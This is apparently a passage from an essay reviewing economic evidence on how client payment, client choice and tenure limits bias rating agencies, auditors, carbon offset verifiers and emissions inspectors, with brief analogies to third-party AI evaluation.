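Banks that sell structured debt can put more pressure on a rating agency than most companies can. They pool mortgages or other loans and sell claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the loans are mediocre. A few banks issue much of this debt, and they repeatedly hire the same three agencies to rate it.

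Efing and Hau found that rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. They studied 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency from 1999 to 2011, most of them European. For each pairing, they measured how much structured debt the issuer had brought to that agency in the surrounding 12 months. They converted the deal's ratings into the average interest premium that investors demand for such ratings, so a lower premium means better ratings. After controlling for features of the deal such as late payments on the underlying loans, they compared how different agencies treated the same issuer.

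Efing and Hau say that a one-standard-deviation increase in business, which here means roughly four times as much business, lowered the premium by 41%, or 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) from an average of 10. This slightly overstates the effect, because they worked in logarithms, and a fall of 0.41 in the logarithm of the premium is a fall of about a third in the premium itself. Bank of America gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch, and by the same estimate a difference of that size would lower the premium by about 15%, or 1.5 basis points. The effect was larger for complicated deals, where outsiders would struggle to spot a favour, and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, when there were few defaults to expose one.

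The method detects only favouritism between banks, so it would have found nothing if the agencies had flattered every bank equally. It is also unclear whether the business led to the good ratings or the good ratings attracted the business, because a bank may take its deals to the agency whose honest opinion is most favourable. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) points out that this practice, known as rating shopping, inflates published ratings through ordinary errors even if no agency gives in to pressure. Readers see the same inflated rating either way, but a ban on rewarding good results would not prevent rating shopping.

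*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), a kind of structured debt central to the 2008 financial crisis. It compares the ratings a leading agency gave them with those the agency's own model implied. Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft reports that the agency adjusted the AAA tranche upwards in 84% of cases and on average added 12.1% of the deal to it. The agency raised the smallest AAA tranches its model allowed from an average of 42.6% of the deal to 69.4%, but added almost nothing to the largest.

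Analysts are supposed to adjust a model when they know something it leaves out, but plausible reasons such as insurance or the experience of a CDO's manager did not explain these adjustments. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Only 1.4% of the AAA ratings the agency gave between 1997 and March 2007 met its own published limit on default risk for that grade.

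This is strong evidence that the agency inflated its ratings, but much weaker evidence of why. Nobody varied how issuers paid it, and its analysts may have shared the optimism of the time. The SEC went through more than two million emails from the agencies and found little beyond a few embarrassing ones. But in its lawsuit against S&P, which Efing and Hau quote, the US Justice Department cited a 2004 memo that gave the managers of client relationships a role in discussions of rating criteria. S&P settled the case for $1.375 billion in 2015.

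Even penalties of that size do not seem to have ended the problem. Some loans carry a higher interest rate if the borrower's rating falls, which gives the borrower a reason to want the old rating kept. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that despite the settlements, agencies are less likely to downgrade such borrowers, and slower to do it, especially when they are among the agency's most profitable clients.

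### Selling other services to a client

A client can also reward an assessor by buying something else from it. In 2015, Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from other services, according to the Money and Banking blog post *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. Rating agencies' contracts are mostly confidential, but in 2010 Indian regulators began requiring agencies to disclose whether they did other business with the companies they rated. This let Baghai and Becker, whose study the blog describes, compare several agencies' ratings of the same issuer. Agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that bought other services from them, and those issuers also defaulted more often. If the higher ratings had come from better information gained by working closely with a client, those issuers should have defaulted less often.

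The evidence on auditors is more divided. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that US companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that consulting fees made auditors less willing to warn that a struggling client might not survive.

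The two results are compatible. If a client goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor, the omission is obvious and investors may sue, so concern for reputation and fear of lawsuits should restrain auditors most when they decide whether to issue a warning. Few people ever find out about a generous estimate of next year's bad debts. Both studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because companies choose how much consulting to buy, and those that buy a lot may differ in ways that affect their accounts regardless of who audits them.

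US lawmakers did not wait for agreement before passing the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling certain services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuation and the design of financial computer systems. The client's audit committee, a group of directors who do not manage the company, must approve most other services in advance. The Act does not cap the fees auditors may earn from permitted services.

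The European Union (EU) added numerical limits in a 2014 regulation that covers auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. It banned many non-audit services and capped an auditor's fees for the permitted ones at 70% of its average audit fees from that client over the previous three years. If one client supplies more than 15% of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards against dependence on that client. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years.

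The EU limits both an auditor's consulting for a client and its reliance on that client for income. An auditor that sells no consulting could still get half its income from one client's audits. A small assessor in a market with few clients, such as AI evaluation, would find it hard to stay under a 15% threshold, because it would need at least seven clients, even if they all pay the same.

### A fee too low for the work

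When the usual fee doesn't cover proper testing, as in Gujarat, an honest assessor loses money on every job. Suppose the fee is $100,000, a full set of tests costs $120,000 and a partial set costs $60,000. The assessor loses $20,000 by doing the work properly and makes $40,000 by skipping tests. A client can create this pressure without ever asking for leniency, just by accepting the lowest bid.

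Raising the fee to $150,000 makes honest work profitable, which assessors need to stay in business, but it doesn't make skipping tests less tempting. The assessor now earns $30,000 by testing properly and $90,000 by cutting corners, so cutting corners still pays $60,000 more. Only a chance of detection, or the assessor's conscience, can offset that difference.

A higher fee can make leniency harder to deter if the client chooses the assessor. In the earlier example of a client worth $500,000, leniency was worth $200,000 and the chance of detection had to reach 20% to deter it. If higher fees make the same client worth $1 million, leniency is worth $400,000 and the chance has to reach 40%, unless the loss from getting caught grows too. That loss might grow if the assessor would also lose other well-paid work.

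A fixed fee that covers a simple job may not cover a complicated one. Verra, a non-profit organisation that registers carbon offset projects, argues in *Beyond the Headlines* that audits of such projects differ too much for standard prices, so the parties most closely involved must negotiate each fee. Varying scope is a problem, but the client doesn't have to do the negotiating. A pool or regulator could set prices by the hour or by the test, though with hourly prices it would have to check that assessors had worked the hours they billed.

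### Pay that depends on the result

Paying an assessor a bonus for a pass is the most obvious conflict of interest, and the easiest to ban. The EU regulation and US rules both forbid audit fees that depend on the outcome. Credit rating agencies, however, have been paid something closer to a success fee. The SEC reported in 2008 that agencies were typically paid only if they issued the rating, though some received a smaller fee for their analysis if the issuer did not go ahead. Griffin and Tang describe how, for CDOs, the issuer's bank and the agency could discuss the assumptions behind a rating. If they did not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

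Paying in full for unfavourable or unpublished results removes this incentive, but not the hope of repeat business. Suppose the assessor in the example also gets a $20,000 bonus for a pass. Leniency is then worth $220,000, and banning the bonus reduces this to $200,000. This year's contract now looks neutral, since the fee is the same whatever the report says, but more than nine-tenths of the incentive to be lenient remains. The ban would have more effect on an assessor that expected to work for the client only once. A stricter ban would not help much, because the client and assessor can expect to work together again without putting it in a contract.

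### Can auditors save carbon offsets?

A carbon offset lets a company pay for a project that reduces emissions elsewhere, such as protecting a forest, and count the reduction as its own. The project's developer hires an auditor from a registry's approved list to check the developer's calculations, and the registry then decides how many credits to issue. In the *Science* editorial *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that nobody should treat these audits as a guarantee. Projects have needed auditors from the beginning, yet more than 80% of issued credits may not reflect real cuts in emissions.

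They blame money and unconscious bias. An auditor that rejected 80% of its clients' credits, as that estimate would require, would soon have no clients. Audits also involve a lot of judgement. Giles told Mongabay of counting more than 100 judgements in a single audit (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025). In one forest project, the auditor accepted a fire risk of zero despite having seen unattended fires on the site.

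Giles and Coglianese reviewed 95 projects on Verra's registry that had claimed too many credits, to find out whether a few bad auditors were responsible. They report, in replies to critics published by REDD-Monitor in *Caveat emptor*, that 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors had taken part in the 305 audits of these projects. Verra answers that only four auditors had validated most of the projects with identified problems, and that the 95 are less than 4% of its projects.

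Both sets of numbers can be true, but neither measures the effect of having clients pay auditors. The 305 audits average about nine for each of the 33 auditors, so it's not surprising that most of the auditors appear at least once. A test would compare how often projects went wrong when developers paid the auditor and when someone else did. In *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, Coglianese says that the 95 projects do not represent the market. The case against client payment in carbon markets rests on studies from other fields, such as the Gujarat experiment, and on the long record of approved projects that turned out to be bad.

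Verra thinks that oversight matters more than who pays. It reviews every audit, has suspended four auditors over 37 rice-growing projects, and began to score auditors' performance in 2024. But Verra earns more when it issues more credits, so it has little incentive to be strict. Giles also mentions an experiment in which financial auditors became more biased towards the client when they had to explain their reasoning to a small panel. Having to defend a judgement they have already formed can apparently make auditors more committed to it.

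Some of the problem would remain even if developers neither chose nor paid the auditors. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist, told the climate news site Drilled that auditors only check whether a project followed the registry's method. If the method is too generous, an honest auditor will confirm an inflated number. The carbon saved also depends on what would have happened to the forest without the project, which nobody can observe. A second auditor can repeat the calculation but can't measure deforestation that didn't happen, so the kind of check that exposed false readings in Gujarat is not available.

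One registry, Isometric, has changed who pays the auditors. It selects and pays them itself, and the buyers of carbon credits pay Isometric. Drilled reports that Giles values this more as an admission of the problem than as a solution, because buyers also benefit when credits are plentiful. A buyer that only needs to meet a target cheaply would not want strict audits, unlike one that cares about the climate.

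The argument is therefore a strong reason not to rely on client-paid auditors as a guarantee, but a much weaker reason to reject outside auditing altogether. Where an auditor can measure the result, changing its incentives can make the report more accurate. Where the rules are lax or nobody can observe the answer, an independent auditor may still catch false documents and ignored fires, but it can't make the final number reliable. AI evaluation includes both kinds of work. Others can repeat a test of how often a model completes a set task, but judging that a developer's safeguards will hold against attackers nobody has yet seen is closer to predicting what would have happened to the forest.

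## Who chooses the assessor

Bond issuers began paying rating agencies and choosing them at the same time. Vehicle emissions tests make it easier to see the effect of choice alone. Many governments require drivers to have their cars' exhaust tested every year or two. For *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites and counted 27 US states that leave the testing to competing private firms and 11 that run their own stations. Where private firms do the testing, the driver picks the garage and wants a pass. The fee is small, and some states fix it by law, so a garage can't openly charge more for being lenient.

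Economists have records of millions of these tests, but they rarely know what the cars were actually emitting, so they have to infer leniency from patterns in the results. Those patterns can have other causes.

### What a garage loses by failing a car

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that drivers in California could generally get garages to help them pass, even though a garage that fails a car can often sell the driver a repair. Similar cars failed about 40% of the time when state officials tested them at the roadside and about 20% of the time at private garages, according to the summary of that work in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001). Drivers know when a garage test is due and can have the car tuned first, which might explain some of the gap. But newer cars tested at dealerships, where the manufacturer's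 warranty covered the repairs, failed at least as often as at the roadside. Garages seem to have been lenient when the driver would have had to pay for repairs, although a driver with a warranty also has less reason to tune the car beforehand.

In the 2001 paper, Hubbard examines why a garage would give up repair work to please a driver. He studied 7,519 cars tested in late 1992 at 29 garages in one part of Fresno and matched about a third of them to their previous test, two years earlier. After he adjusted for price, type of garage and other differences, drivers whose cars had passed had a 70% chance of returning to the same garage, compared with 54% for drivers whose cars had failed. These probabilities are a and b in the earlier inequality, for which the critics of the audit profession had only indirect evidence. The 16-point gap would be somewhat smaller if the data included drivers who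 had gone to a garage elsewhere.

Drivers also avoided garages that failed many other people's cars, even though regulators had blocked publication of the failure rates. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $98 a month in test fees, roughly the price of three tests. This estimate is less reliable than the figures on returning drivers because it depends on differences between only 29 garages, and those with few failures may have attracted drivers in other ways, such as by offering free retests.

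Hubbard's evidence that leniency paid is good, because it counts against other reasons drivers might leave a garage after a fail. Drivers who switched after failing chose the same kinds of garage as those who switched after passing, which suggests they weren't looking for a better mechanic after learning their car was in bad shape. Newcomers to Fresno failed no more often than residents, which counts against the idea that people who move around a lot drive dirtier cars. Garages also did not treat returning drivers worse if they had failed before. The evidence doesn't show how lenient any particular garage was.

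### More rivals, more passes

If drivers leave strict garages, a garage with more rivals nearby risks losing more business by being strict. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined this using 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the neighbourhood and for the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so each rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth.

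Areas with many stations may differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell rather than rose with the number of nearby stations. Competition can't explain that fall, so density must also be linked to something else, perhaps how hard city fleets use their vehicles.

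A second comparison is between older and newer cars. The test reads the car's computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the computer's memory, but some of its self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allow two incomplete checks for model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for later models, so clearing the memory works better on older cars. Each rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. We would expect this pattern if garages were clearing the memory to keep customers. But newer cars also fail less often, so leniency of any kind has less room to raise their pass rate.

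Competition raised pass rates about four times as much at new stations as at established ones. With no rivals nearby, however, new stations had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than established stations. Bennett and colleagues estimate that new stations became the more lenient group only where they had at least five rivals, and the average station had fewer than two. This qualifies their conclusion that newcomers lead a race to the bottom.

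Each rival has only a small effect on leniency, but the total amount of leniency may not be small. Comparing stations with more and fewer rivals can't detect leniency that they all share, and even an isolated garage can lose a driver to one a few miles away. Pierce and Snyder instead looked at what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. Some owners may have repaired their cars in time, but a great many would have had to do so at once to explain this result. The results also dropped off sharply at the legal limit, much as the Gujarat auditors' readings clustered just below the limit there.

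Sweden tried to prevent this problem when it ended a state-owned monopoly on car inspections in 2010. It barred the new private stations from doing anything but inspections, so they could not use a pass to win repair work. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million inspections from 2010 to 2015 and found that competition still raised the pass rate. An early draft estimated that one more competitor raised it by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points. The effect is much larger than New York's in percentage points but fairly close as a share of failures, because about 29% of Swedish cars fail.

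The draft compared each station with itself as competitors opened nearby, which removes any fixed difference between stations but not the effect of changes in the cars. Stations probably opened where the population was growing, and growing towns may also have newer cars. The economists used population to predict the number of competitors, in case competition and pass rates had a common cause, but this helps only if population has no other link to the condition of the cars.

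Sweden's regulator was also doing little to stop leniency. Transportstyrelsen's *PM om fordonsbesiktningsmarknaden januari till och med april 2021* (2021), a memo from the country's transport agency, summarises a review by the national audit office, which found that the share of cars failing had fallen while complaints had risen, and that the agency's supervision was almost non-existent. The Swedish result therefore shows that banning other services isn't enough, but it doesn't show how stations would behave under regular checks.

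Experts who face more competition are sometimes more honest. Rasch and Waibel (2015) used a motorists' association's undercover checks of German garages and found that garages facing more competition were less likely to overcharge. Competition seems to give drivers, who choose the expert, more of what they want, whether that is an honest diagnosis when they need a repair or a pass when they need a certificate.

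### When an inspector changes garage

A client who picks a garage may not know which inspector will test the car, so it matters whether leniency comes from the garage or the inspector. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, followed 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one garage in a northern US state in 2003 and 2004. They estimated each garage's leniency from the cars that other inspectors had tested there, adjusting for differences such as the cars' age and mileage. When inspectors moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher, their own pass rate rose by almost two points, almost immediately. The change was larger at big garages and chains, and smaller for inspectors who did many tests.

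Equipment that passes cars too easily would make every inspector at a garage look lenient. Pierce and Snyder adjusted for this with readings from nearly new cars, which almost always pass an honest test, and the result barely changed. They could not rule out that inspectors who had already decided to become more lenient looked for garages where leniency was welcome. They also warn that a lenient inspector may have influenced the other staff, which would exaggerate the garage's effect.

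They think the inspectors moved only about a fifth of the way because personal ethics persist across jobs. That is plausible, but a small garage's leniency is hard to measure precisely, and that imprecision makes the effect look smaller than it is. Either way, both the firm and the person seem to matter, so a regulator that assigns a firm at random but lets it choose the employee controls only part of the choice.

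### Bribes in Mexico City

In Mexico City in 2003, drivers could take their cars for an emissions test at any of 80 licensed centres in the Federal District. A computer recorded the emissions directly, but the technician typed in the car's details. For a bribe, the technician could test a clean "donor" car and record the result under the dirty car's number plate. The year before, undercover reporters had tried to buy a certificate at seven centres and succeeded at six.

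When a technician uses a donor car, the same car produces two or more results in a row. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, looked for this in the records by checking whether consecutive readings from supposedly different cars were more alike than the cars' age and engine would explain. In a 2012 version of the paper, 63 of the 80 centres showed the pattern. A badly calibrated machine could also make consecutive readings alike, but three further checks supported the method.

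This test identifies centres that cheated, but not how many drivers did. To estimate that, Oliva used the centres with little sign of cheating to predict how often each kind of car would pass honestly, then compared the predictions with actual pass rates across the city. The excess implied that 9.6% of owners had paid a bribe, at about $20 each. In the 2012 version, Oliva applies the figure to owners of old cars and calls it a minimum. Drivers who plan to cheat may choose centres they know take bribes, which leaves cleaner cars at the other centres and makes the honest pass rate look too high. The estimate also depends on a model of how drivers decide between retesting and paying a bribe.

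The centres already had surveillance cameras and unannounced inspections of their equipment. Random assignment would have stopped drivers from seeking out a corrupt centre, but if most centres took bribes, drivers would usually still have found a willing technician. Taking away the client's choice of assessor works much better against leniency meant to win future business than against leniency a client can buy on the spot.

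### Letting investors hire the auditor

None of these studies compares clients who choose their assessor with otherwise similar clients who don't. Mayhew and Pike (2004) made that comparison in the laboratory in *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?* Participants played managers, auditors and investors in small markets. The managers hired and fired the auditor in some markets, and the investors did in others. Auditors compromised their independence significantly less often when the investors had that power.

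The experiment changed who chose the auditor, but the auditor could still lose the client. This suggests that competition for work can encourage honesty if the right people assign it. However, investors in a laboratory are few and have nothing else to attend to, while real shareholders are scattered, own small stakes, and may find out years later, if ever, that an audit was wrong. Shareholders of US companies often vote on the auditor already, but usually on a single candidate the directors have nominated. To give investors a real choice, somebody would have to pay for comparing auditors, and each investor would prefer that someone else did.

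### Designated auditors in South Korea

South Korea periodically takes the choice of auditor away from companies. After a large accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, parliament rewrote the law on outside audits in 2017. A listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must now accept one designated by the Securities and Futures Commission, a government body, for the next three. The rule also covers large unlisted companies whose owners manage them. The first designations applied to the 2020 financial year.

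The company still pays the auditor and negotiates the fee, but it can't threaten to hire somebody else. This gives the auditor more freedom both to object to the accounts and to overcharge, and companies have complained about the cost ever since. The same reform introduced standard audit hours, which depend on a company's size and industry, so a rise in fees or hours after 2020 can't be attributed to designation alone. Designation also brings in a new auditor, so any improvement could come from the change of auditor instead.

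Older evidence comes from a narrower Korean scheme, in which the regulator designated auditors for companies that seemed especially likely to manipulate their profits. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, compared these companies with others that had chosen their own auditors. Those with designated auditors had lower discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends most on managers' judgement and is therefore the easiest to inflate. This supports designation, but the companies knew that the regulator suspected them, and may have reported more cautiously whoever audited them.

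In 2024, the country's Financial Services Commission announced a plan to let companies with good oversight of their audits postpone designation for three years. This would reduce costs for the companies that need designation least, provided that the regulator can distinguish companies that oversee their audits well from those that only document their oversight well.

### The board that never assigned a rating

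In May 2010, the US Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped banks from choosing which agency gave the first rating to each new structured debt product they issued. A board made up mostly of investors would have chosen the agency instead. The board could have used a lottery or favoured agencies with better records, but it could not have considered the issuer's preference. The issuer could have bought further ratings afterwards.

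The final Dodd–Frank Act, passed that July, left the board out. Section 939F instead required the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate. The SEC's staff published their *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012. The main argument for assignment was that issuers could no longer shop for the most generous rating and that small agencies would have a chance to win work from the big three.

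Opponents argued that an agency guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government-approved one. The board would also have needed a fair way to compare the agencies' accuracy, which is hard when a product may take years to default. The staff recommended a public discussion rather than a rule. The SEC held one in May 2013 but did not adopt an assignment system.

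The staff also considered relying on an existing SEC rule that makes issuers give other agencies the same information they give the agency they hire, so that the others can publish unsolicited ratings. In principle, these ratings could have the same effect as those of Egan-Jones, whose arrival made S&P more responsive to risk. But Egan-Jones's subscribers paid for its work. An agency that publishes an unsolicited rating of a complicated product has to cover the cost itself, and few agencies published any.

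### Lottery, regulator or readers

A lottery, designation by a regulator and choice by the report's readers all stop the client from choosing, but they give the assessor different incentives. Under a pure lottery, an assessor gets no extra work for being lenient or for writing an excellent report.

Letting readers choose the assessor encourages honest reporting more than a lottery does, provided the readers want accuracy and can recognise it. Suppose a client is worth $500,000 to an assessor, and readers rehire the assessor 40% of the time after a false pass and 60% of the time after an honest fail. The false pass then costs the assessor $100,000 in expected business, even before any penalty. This advantage disappears if readers can't tell the two reports apart. If they would rather see a pass, as an investor who already owns the bond being rated might, the assessor again has a reason to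 give a false one, this time to please the readers.

A regulator has more time and expertise than most readers, and can match an assessor's skills to the job, which a simple lottery can't do. But an assessor chosen by a regulator has a reason to please it. A government that has just approved a product, or wants a national industry to succeed, may not welcome bad news about it. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria for assessors and drawing lots among those who qualify, so that officials don't decide who examines whom.

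### Competence, cost and the incentive to excel

Any licensed garage can test almost any car, but an assessor drawn at random to rate a complex bond or test an AI model might not know how. Restricting the draw to assessors with the right skills works well only if there are enough of them. If there are only two, a client has an even chance of getting either one and can try to stay on good terms with both. The draw still helps, since neither assessor can win extra work by being lenient, but the client can more easily arrange favours outside the contract.

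How much people lose when they can't choose their assessor depends on what they based the choice on. Habte (2018), in *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market*, estimated that Swedish drivers would pay SEK 41, or 9% of the average price of an inspection, to avoid driving one more kilometre. At that rate, sending a driver to a station 10 kilometres further away would be nearly as bad as doubling the price. When the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted states to move emissions tests to central stations, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that most motorists would have to travel to less convenient places at great expense. A regulator can avoid most of the extra travel by assigning each driver at random to one of the nearby stations. Distance matters much less when assessors travel to the client or work remotely. The larger risk then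 is that an assigned assessor overcharges a client who can't switch to another, which Gujarat dealt with by fixing the fee.

Honest assessment also costs the clients who would otherwise have received a false pass. Oliva estimated that ending the cheating in Mexico City and making retests more expensive would save lives worth about $1.5 million but cost car owners $3.7 million. That is a reason to reconsider the test or the standard, but a poor reason to let drivers choose the centre, because the owners who avoid the cost that way are those willing to pay a bribe rather than those for whom a repair makes least sense.

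The most serious objection is that assigned assessors have no reason to excel, but it assumes that clients reward excellence. In New York, stations competed for drivers by passing more cars. Where clients want accuracy, as the cleaner plants in Gujarat did, taking away their choice removes a useful reward that the regulator has to replace. The regulator could give accurate assessors more tickets in the lottery. If four assessors share 100 assignments equally, each gets 25, but if the most accurate one has two tickets and the others have one each, it can expect 40 and the others 20 each. This would require a reliable measure of accuracy. Without one, the regulator might give the extra tickets to the assessors whose reports it found most convenient.

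## Limits on how long an assessor keeps a client

An assessor may become lenient after working with the same client for long enough, even if the client never thinks of replacing it. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, found that Fortune 1000 companies, among the largest in the country, had kept the same auditor for about 22 years on average. An audit firm that stays that long learns how the company works and where to look for problems. But its staff also get used to the managers and to last year's tests, and the firm has a steady income to protect.

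Audit regulators have tried three kinds of limit. Under partner rotation, the person who leads the audit hands over to a colleague in the same firm. The files, methods and most of the team stay, so the firm loses little knowledge, but it still wants to keep the client. Firm rotation makes the whole firm leave, which ends its income from the audit and loses much of what it has learned. Retendering only requires the company to invite bids, and the current auditor may bid and win.

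The EU's 2014 audit regulation uses all three. The lead partner must change after seven years and the firm after ten, though a country may let the firm stay for 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if it adds a second auditor. The old firm can't return for four years and must give its successor a file on the client. Tapestry Networks (2014) reported that the UK competition authority had decided to make the 350 largest listed companies retender their audits every ten years.

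### The last years of a term

A limit on tenure makes leniency worth less each year. Suppose the assessor of the earlier client, who pays $100,000 a year, must leave after five years. At the first report, the assessor still has four more years of fees to gain, or $400,000. Leniency raises the chance of keeping them by 40 percentage points, so it is worth $160,000. By the fourth report, only one year of fees remains, so leniency is worth $40,000, less than the expected cost of $50,000 from a 5% chance of losing $1 million. Leniency therefore pays in the first three years but not in the last two. A successor who will read the files may also raise the chance of detection, which researchers call the embarrassment effect.

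However, the EU's four-year ban covers only the audit, so the old firm can still hope to sell the company consulting. If the firm is hoping for a $200,000 contract and leniency again raises its chances by 40 percentage points, shading the final report is worth $80,000, which makes leniency profitable again.

An assessor that can't win another term also has less reason to work hard. It may still be willing to report a problem but not bother to look for one. About 59% of the larger US audit firms told GAO that, under firm rotation, they would probably move their most experienced staff to other clients near the end of a term.

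### Why voluntary changes are poor evidence

Most research on auditors' tenure comes from countries where companies may keep an auditor indefinitely, and much of it supports long tenure. In the US, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more likely when the auditor had been in place for three years or less. But a company's problems may have caused the change of auditor, rather than resulted from it. A company falsifying its accounts has a reason to get rid of an auditor who might notice, and an auditor who suspects fraud has a reason to resign. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) points out that companies also change auditors when they are in financial trouble or have fallen out with the old one.

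Voluntary changes also can't be used to study how auditors behave at the end of a fixed term, because an auditor that can always hope for another year doesn't have one. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced its clients to find new auditors, but Andersen's staff had not done their audits knowing that another firm would take over. The new auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful with Andersen's old clients. Studies of whether audits improved after these changes have had conflicting results.

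Even a law that limits tenure is not always a good test of rotation's effects. According to Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Spain adopted mandatory rotation around 1990 but dropped it before any company had to change auditors. A study that found no difference between the years with and without the Spanish rule therefore provides little evidence about the effects of rotation.

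### Italy's nine-year limit

Italy passed a law in 1975 requiring companies to rotate audit firms, and has applied it to all listed companies since the mid-1980s, with a nine-year limit. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) examined fees and hours around each change. Outgoing auditors did not reduce their effort in the final year, but they charged 7% more than normal. Incoming auditors charged 16% less than normal while working 17% more hours, which works out to about 28% less per hour. Their later fees were above normal and more than made up for the discount.

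The extra hours reflect the work of learning about a new client. The discount is more worrying, because an auditor that starts at a low price has to keep the client for several years to recover the money. Being strict is therefore riskiest for the auditor early on, when it still knows little about the company. The same study found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in an auditor's first three years with a client than in later years, and concluded that the Italian evidence did not support compulsory rotation. South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010, and according to Horton and colleagues, a study of hours, fees and quality there had similar results.

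Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied the same rule, looking at the years before an auditor had to leave. Until 2006, Italian companies appointed an auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. In the first two terms the auditor could hope for reappointment, but in the third it knew it would have to leave. The study compared the accounts of 171 companies across the three terms, using data from 1985 to 2004.

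Since nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, the researchers used a rough sign of inflated profits. Working capital is, roughly, what a company has in stock and is owed by customers, less its short-term bills. If it grows faster than sales, managers may be booking revenue too early or overvaluing stock. The abnormal part is

abnormal working capital = this year's working capital − last year's × (this year's sales ÷ last year's sales)

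If a company had €20 million of working capital last year and its sales rose by 10%, the formula predicts €22 million. If the company reports €25 million, €3 million is abnormal. On average, the abnormal amount was 1.2% of sales lower in the third term than in the first, so the accounts had become more cautious.

Both Italian studies find better accounts late in an auditor's stay, but they draw opposite conclusions. The limit creates those good years if auditors improve because they no longer need to please the client, but cuts them short if auditors improve because they have learned more. Horton and colleagues say that the data can't separate the two explanations. I expect learning to matter most between the first and second terms, where simple averages of the abnormal amounts did not differ significantly, which slightly favours the first explanation. The finding about the first three years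 favours the learning explanation.

Of the suspensions that Italy's stock market regulator imposed on audit partners between 1992 and 2004, 58% concerned auditors in their first three years with a client. Only 39% of the company-years in the study of the three terms fell in those first three years, so new auditors seem to have had more than their share of serious failures. The accounting measure has a limit, since lower reported profits are not always more accurate. An auditor who was needlessly harsh in the last term would look good on it.

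### Changing the partner or the whole firm

Since 2006 Italy has also required the lead partner to change, at first after six years. This let Horton and colleagues compare 74 changes of partner within a firm with 76 changes of firm between 2006 and 2012. A new firm always brings a new partner, so they estimated what changing the firm added. Partner rotation was associated with a 26% to 36% fall in their three measures of abnormal accounting. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement, and investors' reactions suggested they trusted reported earnings less after a change of firm.

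Horton and colleagues suggest that partner rotation may have worked in Italy only because firms rotated too. Every Italian partner in the study knew that a rival firm would eventually see the files. Without that prospect, a new partner who finds a colleague's mistake has a reason to keep quiet, since correcting it would embarrass the firm and annoy the client.

The US has only partner rotation, which makes it a natural place to study its effects, but two studies there disagree. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2018) found little sign that a new partner improved the audit. They also found that outgoing partners worked fewer hours in the last two years of their five-year term than in the first three. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryan (2016) found that companies corrected their past accounts more often after a new partner arrived, which suggests that new partners sometimes expose old errors.

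### The Netherlands and the EU reform

Dutch companies changed auditors early because their parliament had adopted an eight-year limit in 2012. The government replaced it with the EU's ten-year limit in 2015, but many companies had already switched. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (De Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld, 2020) found that 74 of 114 listed companies changed auditor at least once between 2012 and 2016.

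As in Italy, auditors gave discounts to win attractive clients. At companies in the main Dutch share index, audit fees fell by an average of 9.4% in the first year, while at other listed companies they rose by an average of 16.3%. A few large increases account for much of that rise, since the median was 0.9%. At least one company used the change to cut the audit back to the legal minimum, which readers of the audit report may not notice.

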